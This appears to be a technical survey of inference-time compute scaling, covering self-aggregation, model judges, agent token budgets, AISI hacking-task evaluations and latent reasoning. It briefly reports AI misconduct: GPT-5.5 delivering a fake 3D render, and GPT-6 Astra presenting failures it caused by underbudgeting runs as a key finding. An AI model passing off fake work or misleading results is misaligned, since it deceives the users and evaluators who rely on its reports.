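*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that merges solutions repeatedly. The method starts with a population of solutions, has the model merge small groups of them into new solutions, and uses those as the next population. At the end, it picks a solution at random or takes a vote.

A simple model shows when this should work. Let c be the share of correct solutions and K the group size. Suppose the model produces a correct solution with probability r if its group contains at least one, and never otherwise. The share in the next round is then

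r × (1 − (1 − c)^K)

With groups of four (K = 4) and r = 0.8, the share of correct solutions rises from 20 percent to 47, 74 and then 80 percent over three rounds, and a final vote would almost certainly return the right answer. A vote at the start would have failed if any wrong answer had more than 20 percent. While correct solutions are rare, each round multiplies their share by about K × r. The share therefore grows only if r is greater than 1/K, the chance of picking the one correct solution in a group at random. If the model does worse than random, perhaps because the common mistake is more persuasive, the population will lose its correct solutions.

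Each extra round adds to the wait because it can't begin until the previous one finishes. Wen and colleagues' repeated version limits this by stopping as soon as eight reviewers agree. It used an average of 36.4 model calls per AIME 2024 problem, including the 25 original attempts, which leaves about 1.4 rounds of review. Calls are only a rough measure of compute here, because each reviewer has to read the whole pool before it starts writing. The eight reviewers are the same model, so they can all agree on the same mistake.

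### Serial and parallel use of one budget

Merging answers in rounds allows a direct comparison of serial and parallel scaling. With groups of one, the model repeatedly revises its own answer. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* reports that even groups of two did significantly better, and that the full method beat both purely serial and purely parallel scaling. In 2024, Snell and colleagues had found only a slight advantage for revision over independent attempts, with a model they had to train to revise.

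Zheng and colleagues varied the number and length of chains for their smallest model on AIME 2024, with total budgets from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and a vote at the end. Accuracy differed substantially depending on how the same budget was split, and adding or lengthening chains did not always help. A budget of 64,000 tokens could be split into 64 chains of 1,000 tokens, most of which would stop before reaching an answer, or two chains of 32,000, which are too few for a useful vote. The best split lies between these extremes and depends on how many tokens it takes to solve the problem once.

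### Model judges and written criteria

For an essay or a piece of advice, the system also needs a way to judge quality. The cheapest judge is another language model that compares two answers or scores each one. The gain depends on how often the judge is right. Suppose the quality of a model's essays follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Always picking the better of two essays would gain 5.6 points on average. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time, however large the difference in quality, picks the worse essay the other 30 percent of the time and gains 5.6 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 2.2 points. Larger batches give such a judge more chances to rate a bad answer too highly, as with the learned verifiers that Gao and colleagues studied.

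With written criteria, or a rubric, the judge answers a list of smaller questions instead of giving an overall impression. For advice on chest pain, the list might include whether the answer says when to call an ambulance and whether it asks how long the pain has lasted. The judge is then less likely to reward a confident tone. But someone has to write the rubric, and an answer gets no credit for a good point the rubric's writer did not foresee.

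DeepSeek's 2025 reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria for each question, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It can use more inference compute by repeating the whole judgment and adding up the scores. Eight judgments give totals from 8 to 80, which can separate answers that would tie on a single score. DeepSeek found that the model's choices improved with more judgments, and improved further when a second model filtered out poor judgments. Like voting, repetition reduces random errors but does not remove a judge's consistent preferences.

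Model judges come fairly close to human judges on professional work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, a test made of real work tasks, agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. The center still objects to using AI judges for its own test of freelance projects because they have the same limitations as the AI workers. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a fake 3D render. A judge has to open the project file and inspect the geometry to catch the fake, and a model that can't reliably operate the software can't be relied on to do this.

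Li and colleagues add that an apparent improvement may reflect only the preferences of one judge, especially if its prompt and criteria are secret. Using the same judge to select answers and measure the gain makes this problem worse, because the measurement repeats the judge's mistakes.

### Preferring their own work

A judge may also favor its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested this on summaries in the GPT-4 era. It converted scores to shares, so if GPT-4 gave 3 points to its own summary and 2 to one by Claude 2, Claude 2's share was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. A share below one half could reflect bias, or the stronger model may have written the better summary. Separating the two requires a different grader. The paper also found that GPT-4 was significantly better than two weaker models at recognizing its own text.

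Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

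A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch considered better, so higher quality can't explain the preference. The standard came from a single organization, though, and its staff may have their own preferences about style.

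This bias does little harm when one model wrote all the candidates, because it favors them all equally. It matters more when a system compares answers from different models or has to decide whether a draft needs more work. A model that overrates its first draft will stop there even if it has budget left. Hong also found that the models relied on their first attempts in research tasks.

### Ranking shares for a year

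Forecasts can be checked objectively only after the event, too late to help choose among answers. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more reasoning improves forecasts of share prices. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, three models ranked 100 American shares by expected return over the next five sessions. The researchers simulated buying the top ten and betting against the bottom ten, holding each position for five days and paying 0.1 percent on every trade. Within each model, only the reasoning setting changed. The experiment produced 808,800 predictions.

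The table gives the change in daily return from raising reasoning from the lowest setting to "low", in hundredths of a percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | Market data only | News with company names | News with names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to +19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to +9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to +9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to +9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to +4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to +4.4) |
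| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to +7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to +7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to +6.2) |

None of the nine comparisons shows a reliable gain, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a valuable one. All nine include a gain of 0.04 percent a day, which is worth about 10 percent a year. Chen and Wang had set 0.0025 percent a day as the smallest gain worth having. Narrowing even the tightest interval to that size would take about 300 times as much data, or nearly three centuries of trading. The hundreds of thousands of predictions add little precision, because all the shares on a given day are combined into a single daily return.

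The models also differed in how much they reasoned. The study's totals imply that GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort wrote only about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 shares, so its results provide almost no evidence about long reasoning. DeepSeek's results are a much better test, because it averaged about 22,000 reasoning tokens per batch across its three reasoning settings. Its maximum setting did not reliably do better than no reasoning.

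Chen and Wang also ran every request three times on 48 of the dates. With names removed from the news, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's return in all three runs, by an average of 9 hundredths of a percent a day, which they classify as harm. But one of these runs was part of the full-year test, where low reasoning came out slightly ahead. Repeating the requests averages out randomness in the model but not in the market, so the loss may be specific to those dates. On the same news, the effect for GPT was +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 hundredths of a percent a day in its three runs, so a single favorable backtest is poor evidence for paying for more reasoning.

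Most of the portfolios lost money at both settings. If the inputs contain little information about next week's prices, more reasoning can't help much.

### Gains on open-ended work

*Quant-Arena* (2026) has agents research and write a trading strategy, which is more work than scoring shares. Six of the nine models scored best below their highest effort setting. Opus, for example, scored 44.28 out of 100 at medium and 41.39 at maximum. This is not evidence that more effort lowers scores, because three models did best at their highest setting and, with about four settings per model, chance would produce only about two.

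One model, GPT-6 Astra, did gain, with its score rising from 43.70 at high effort to 51.29 at a higher setting, where it added a filter for market conditions and kept its money in cash on most days. The extra reasoning led to a different design, but the benchmark runs each setting only once, so it can't show how often that would happen again.

The Olympiad proofs are stronger evidence that heavy inference compute can work without an automatic check, because they had no final number to compare and people graded them afterward. But mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, so a model can learn to find gaps in one, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did. Advice and design have no standard that strict. On HealthBench, which grades health advice by written criteria, scores level off as models use more compute. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic,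 the result had too much information to communicate clearly, while the human designer drew a simple chart.

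## Agents with budgets of millions of tokens, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, using more inference compute still mostly meant having a model write more text, in one long chain or in several. An agent also uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line. It takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. These results contain information that was not in the question or the model's weights, so the agent can keep making progress where more reasoning alone would not help.

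Deep research systems were the first such products to reach a wide public. Google released one in December 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025 with a system that used a version of o3 to search the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then write a report with citations. Anthropic described its system in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent plans the search and assigns parts of it to subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search separately and report back. In one test, the task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched step by step and failed.

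On Anthropic's internal research test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running on the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams of agents about 15 times as many, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using more tokens. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. That is only a correlation. The choice of model also mattered, since switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

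### Where the tokens go

Most of the tokens an agent processes are repeated from earlier calls. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole history each time. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each round, meaning one action and its result, adds 2,000. After 60 rounds the history is 125,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 3.8 million tokens in total. Providers can store the KV cache from earlier calls and charge much less for text they have already processed.

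Agents use some of their rounds to correct mistakes. A programming agent may run its tests, see one fail, change the code and run the tests again. This uses more tokens than writing the program once, but the failed test gives the agent evidence of a mistake it might have missed when rereading its own reasoning.

A long session eventually outgrows the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. Context compaction replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that work can continue. If the software cuts the history in the example to 10,000 tokens every 60 rounds, each 60 rounds use about 4.1 million tokens, and a budget of 50 million lasts about 720 rounds. The summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as an approach that has already failed.

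Subagents reduce rereading because each one starts with a short history. Ten subagents that each work for 20 rounds would read about 4.8 million tokens in total. One agent doing all 200 rounds without compaction would read about 41 million, if its context window could hold the whole history. But subagents can't see one another's discoveries, and the lead agent sees only what they choose to report. Anthropic therefore considered most programming less suited to subagents than research, since fewer parts of it are independent.

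### What larger budgets bought

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets in hacking tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used, and models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

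In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this AISI work to other fields. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the model learned whether each answer was right, or received a partial score on health questions. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement that it had answered. The models could answer up to 999 times per run, and compaction began at 130,000 tokens. A separate model ended any run after three equivalent answers in a row. The researchers also reused results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

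| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
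| HealthBench Hard (health advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking tasks) | 71 | – | 50 million | still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | still rising for three of five models |

The budgets count all tokens the model reads and writes. For the two programming benchmarks, the gains are measured from a budget at the upper end of the usual range, which explains why they look so small next to another AISI figure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on these two benchmarks and by about 22 percent on the mathematics and expert questions. So most of the gain on programming tasks came within budgets that some evaluators already allowed.

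The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to about one and a half problems out of 12, and the newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because it is based on 100 questions. The gain there was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Their curves can therefore never fall, and in runs without feedback they are closer to measuring coverage than the accuracy of the answer a user would receive. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models kept correct answers once they found them.

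### Why health answers stopped improving

All six models' scores on HealthBench leveled off within 16,000 tokens. Every run without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, before it had used its budget of 10 million tokens. The models had no tools, so the result doesn't show what they could achieve by using 10 million tokens to search the medical literature.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that answering the questions may depend mainly on what a model already knows, or that the grader, the small model GPT-4o-mini, may not detect further improvement. A second or third answer did help on HealthBench, raising the share of runs scoring above the median by 14 percentage points, probably because several short answers fit within the first 16,000 tokens.

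Letting the models answer again raised scores on every benchmark, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The models kept finding new correct answers on that benchmark for about a dozen attempts, while three or four attempts gave most of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

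On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92 percent of such runs stopped because the model repeated answers. For most of these, a larger budget would have changed nothing unless something prompted the model to try a different approach.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalyzed their runs to compare one long attempt with ten shorter attempts with the same total budget. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

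| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Parallel runs did much better on questions the models answered without tools. On tasks where an agent has to build on its earlier actions, ten runs needed a very large total budget before each was long enough to finish anything. For example, if ten runs share 10 million tokens equally, each gets 1 million, so none can complete a repair that takes 2 million.

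These figures again measure coverage, so they overstate what a user would gain on health advice, where no test can pick out the best answer. The advantage of parallel runs also shrank in newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though 12 problems are too few to measure such small differences reliably.

Newer models were better at using large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and were more consistent. They solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed the comparison and were more consistent on five, but they needed fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small budget would therefore miss part of the improvement from one generation to the next.

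### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI found a fairly regular relation between the time a skilled person needs for a task and the fewest tokens with which any tested agent had solved it. The data cover 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR. The relation is a power law:

tokens ≈ c × (human time)^b

AISI estimates that b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and twice as many if b is 1. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

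Those round figures grow faster than the exponent implies. A 40-hour week contains 2,400 minutes, so if b = 1, a week-long task would use 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Going from thousands of tokens to billions is an increase of at least 100,000 times. The figures would fit better if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens, because tokens would then grow faster than task length. The data also leave out unsolved tasks and failed attempts, and AISI notes wide variation around the trend.

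AISI estimates that a larger task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where agents rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it also lowers estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI calculated this horizon as the length of hacking task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased it from about two hours to 14 hours for the leading models. The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, or by a factor of about 1.6 on average for each doubling of the budget.

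The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months, though this is only approximate because the earlier estimate covers a longer period. Forecasts that extend such trends therefore depend on the token budget used to measure them.

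### More ability, or just a longer task?

Rising token use may mean that AI progress depends on ever higher running costs. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that much of the recent improvement came from using more compute at inference. A developer pays for training once, but a user pays for inference on every task, so gains that depend on more inference can't continue once an AI costs more than a person.

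In February 2026, Greenblatt replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the cost of running a model can rise because it does larger tasks or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same task. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5. If this year's model does four-hour tasks for $20, it still costs 5 percent as much as the person. If it needs $200 for a four-hour task, it costs 50 percent as much, and another tenfold rise in relative cost would make it five times as expensive as the person. Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling.

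Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise at first roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Past some length, returns diminish, and doubling the time horizon might take, for example, eight times the compute. With a better model, returns start to diminish at a longer task length. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt illustrated the argument with invented data.

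Ord, replying the same day, thought the distinction had merit but wasn't sure that Greenblatt had drawn it in the right place. He estimated by eye from METR's data that the time horizons of some models at first grew as the fifth power of compute or faster, which is better than proportional. But the budget at which a model gave the best value still seemed to be rising in newer models, even per hour of human work. Ord also pointed out that the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was not cheaper at every task length.

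Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, and Ord agreed. An agent that expects a large budget may leave an essential part of the task until late. It would then score nothing when cut off early, even if it could have done well had it known the budget was small. AISI's curves also come from long runs, so they too can understate how well a model does on small budgets and exaggerate the gain from extra tokens.

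AISI's power law at least roughly supports the proportional part of Greenblatt's picture. AISI's hacking runs were also inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even with ten failures for every success, each success would cost about as much as an hour or so of a specialist's time. But neither result shows how the cost per human hour changes from one model to the next, and settling the dispute would require that comparison. The cost per human hour is rising if the cost of completed tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

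Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The short runs use at most 40 million tokens per success. The long ones use at least 117 million, because 70 percent of them use 50 million tokens and fail. Repeating short runs seems more efficient, but if they succeed only on easy tasks, no number of them will solve the others.

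### Budgets beyond those used in training

A model's training also affects how large a budget it can use. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, distinguishes models that stop improving at the largest budgets used in their training from those that keep improving beyond them. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation. A model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens shows some compute extrapolation if it still benefits from a million.

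The exact definition starts from N, the compute per task below which 99 percent of the training compute falls. This prevents a rare exception from hiding the effect. If every training task used 10^17 FLOP except one that used 10^21, the model would have learned little about using 10^21, and succeeding with that much should still count as extrapolation. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

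- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- The slope compares the gains beyond N with those predicted by the curve below N.

Suppose a model's score rises by ten points for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 60 percent at N. The curve predicts 70 percent at 10N. If the model scores 65 percent there, it has made half the predicted gain, so its slope is 0.5. If it stops improving at 20N, its ceiling is 20.

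Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 showed little or no compute extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. R1-Zero's training fits the first claim, since its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of its answers. But Snell and colleagues' 2024 revision model kept improving well past the number of revisions used in its training, so some extrapolation may be older than Tillman suggests.

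The main difficulty is that outsiders don't know N, because companies don't publish how much compute each training task received. AISI found that recent models can use 10 to 50 times the budget usual in other evaluations, but this can't establish a ceiling without knowing the budget used in training. A company might have trained its newer models on longer tasks. Compaction complicates the comparison further, because it splits one long task into a series of contexts that may each be no longer than those in training.

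Tillman expects higher ceilings in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognize small steps forward, and thinks they could reach a thousand or even a million times N. That would make safety testing much harder, because an evaluator who can use only ten times N would learn little about what someone with a thousand times N could do.

### Plotting scores against spending

Noam Brown, who had built the poker programs that gained so much from search, argued in a post on X in June 2026 for reporting benchmark scores against spending. A single score for each model can mislead, because the ranking can change with the amount spent. If one model scores 60 percent at $1 a task and 65 percent at $10, and another scores 50 and 75 percent, the first is better at $1 and the second at $10. A table that lists the first model's score at $1 and the second's at $10 would suggest that the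 second is better by 15 points.

Published results rarely contain enough information to make such a plot. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including company announcements, leaderboards and papers, that reported scores on the study's five main benchmarks. Of these, 69 percent gave no token budget and 93 percent gave no cost limit.

Dollars are easier to compare than tokens, because a token from a large model costs more to produce and a token that the model rereads costs less. But prices also include profit margins and discounts, and they change, so the dollar cost of the same run can change without any change in the model. Reporting both tokens and dollars would solve most of this. Ideally, the evaluator would also tell the agent its budget at the start and run it separately at each budget level, to avoid the problem Greenblatt raised.

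### Two large projects with reliable checks

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take about 2^64 operations instead of 2^128. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

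Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. That cost is 10,000 times the average for AISI's hacking runs, and would pay for about 1,000 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. In Greenblatt's terms, the spending was already in the range of what people cost, but the reviewers' failure to find the attack in two years suggests that people would not have found it for the same money. We can't tell from one success whether $10,000 would have been enough, or how many other schemes would survive the same effort.

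The second project is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents had to write its steps in a form that software can check.

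This kind of work suits a large team of agents because a long proof divides into many smaller statements. Once the checker has accepted one agent's proof of a statement, other agents can use the statement without reading the proof. Three dozen agents working around the clock for 11 days would put in about 9,500 hours, which would take a single agent at the same speed more than a year.

Such projects benefit from a check that can reject a bad step at any time, so the agent knows when to keep working. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also finds progress on tasks that are hard to score, but can't measure it as precisely.

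In Epoch AI's November tests based on its own staff's work, models showed weaknesses that a larger budget may not fix. They relied on their first attempts in research tasks, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the main findings. An agent that accepts its first attempt will stop with most of a large budget unused, as models did on health questions in AISI's tests. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks, though the two score about the same on its index of benchmarks.

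## Reasoning without written tokens, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

At the end of 2024, reasoning models such as o1 used extra inference compute by writing more tokens. Some researchers thought this was wasteful because most words in a chain of thought serve only to make the sentences readable. They worked on latent reasoning, in which the model keeps intermediate results as internal numbers instead of writing them out as text.

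### One word between steps

A written token holds very little of what a model has computed. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose layers pass along 5,280 numbers for each token. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 84,480 bits of raw storage. The model then picks one token from a vocabulary of 65,536, a choice that can convey at most 16 bits.

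The model can still use some of the other numbers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but not what the layers above it did. Suppose a 30-layer model computes at layer 28 that x = 7. When it processes the next token, only layers 29 and 30 can use that result. If the model writes "7", the result enters at the first layer, and all 30 layers can use it.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that writing out reasoning makes precise computation possible, because choosing a token commits the model to a single path, but that this also risks an early mistake.

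There are two main ways around the bottleneck. A system can feed the model's final internal state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Or it can use recurrent depth, sending each token through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. A model with recurrent depth is also called a looped transformer.

### Coconut

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried a method called Coconut, which feeds the last layer's output back into the model where the numbers for the next word would normally go. They call each of these outputs a continuous thought. After a fixed number of them, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

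They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages:

1. Train it on ordinary written chains of thought.
2. Replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, and train the model to write the remaining steps and the answer.
3. Replace the first two steps, then the first three, and so on until no written steps are left.

Training scores only the remaining text. The thoughts therefore don't have to encode the deleted words, only to help predict what comes after them.

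The tests were GSM8K and two sets of logic questions, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA question gives interconnected statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the answer among many that don't.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
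| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, deleted steps not replaced | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, but it generated only 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. Its thoughts did help. Pause tokens give the model the same extra runs without feeding anything back, and they scored ten points lower than Coconut.

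On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but most of that gain evidently came from gradually removing the written steps during training, not from the continuous thoughts that replaced them. A model trained in the same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps, scored within two points of Coconut. Written reasoning was also a weak baseline on this test, scoring barely higher than answering immediately.

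### Does a thought hold several options?

Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can keep several possible next steps open, so that the model searches them in parallel. They made the model return to text early and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next step. In one problem, the most likely category after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33, with the rest spread over other options. After the second thought, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", not "lempus", so a model that had written "lempus" would have been on the wrong path. Across the test set, the probabilities were also more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

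This is consistent with a search but doesn't prove one. An ordinary language model also spreads its probability over several words before picking one, and that may reflect uncertainty rather than several lines of reasoning. The good ProsQA score without any thoughts is another reason to doubt that the model is searching.

Later results are mixed on whether one continuous thought can hold several reasoning paths. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that it can. It also reports that a two-layer transformer, trained from scratch to use continuous thoughts, did better than a 12-layer model that wrote its reasoning on ProsQA questions with three or four steps. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that evenly weighted mixtures collapsed at both model sizes it examined. Small models trained for the purpose can probably hold several paths, but there is little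 evidence that larger models would do so on ordinary problems.

Coconut is also slow to train. When a model learns from written text, every token is known in advance, so a chip can process them all in parallel. But the model can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. Training with n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 passes in sequence, which would be a serious obstacle for chains as long as those of reasoning models. The method also still needed written chains of thought to learn from, since without the training stages that used them it did no better than answering immediately.

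### Running the same layers again

In 2016 Alex Graves proposed an early form of recurrent depth called adaptive computation time, which lets a network vary the number of steps it uses for each piece of input. The network produces a halting score after each step and stops when the scores add up to at least 1. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it stops at the third step. The output is an average of the three results with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where the last weight is reduced so that they add up to 1. Training penalizes extra steps with a "ponder cost" to discourage unnecessary ones. The Universal Transformer later combined this halting rule with a transformer that repeats its layers, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) recounts.

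Geiping and colleagues built the first large language model of this kind, called Huginn. It has eight layers. For each token:

1. Two layers turn the input into internal numbers.
2. A block of four layers takes these numbers together with a state, which starts out random, and produces a new state. The block repeats this r times, and it receives the original input again every time.
3. Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

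With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32 so the model would work with different amounts of compute.

The first two attempts failed. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the looped state, so 32 loops were no better than one. Changes to the block's design and a lower learning rate fixed these problems.

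Running k layers r times takes about as much arithmetic as running k × r different layers once, but the model stores only k. The rule of thumb for inference becomes

compute per token ≈ 2 × (parameters used once + r × parameters in the loop)

Huginn has about 3.5 billion parameters, with 2 billion outside the loop and 1.5 billion inside it. At 32 loops, it uses as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters.

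### What more loops buy

| Loops | Layers run | Compute equals an ordinary model of | Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Science facts (SciQ) | Choosing a sentence's ending (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 84.8% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 36 | 14 billion | 32.5% | 91.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 68 | 26 billion | 34.4% | 93.6% | 48.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 50 billion | 38.2% | 93.5% | 65.2% |

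Scores on factual recall stopped improving after 16 loops, while scores on the harder science questions kept rising. The late jump on HellaSwag is doubtful, because Geiping and colleagues also describe performance on that test as close to its peak after eight loops. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and 42.1 percent with 32. It also wrote out a chain of thought on this test, so loops and written reasoning can work together.

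Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the same layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, that model solved 2.2 percent of GSM8K and the looped model solved 10.2 percent. So looping helps when the number of stored parameters is fixed. But the looped model used about 14 times as much compute per token, and the comparison doesn't show how well a larger ordinary model would have done with that compute.

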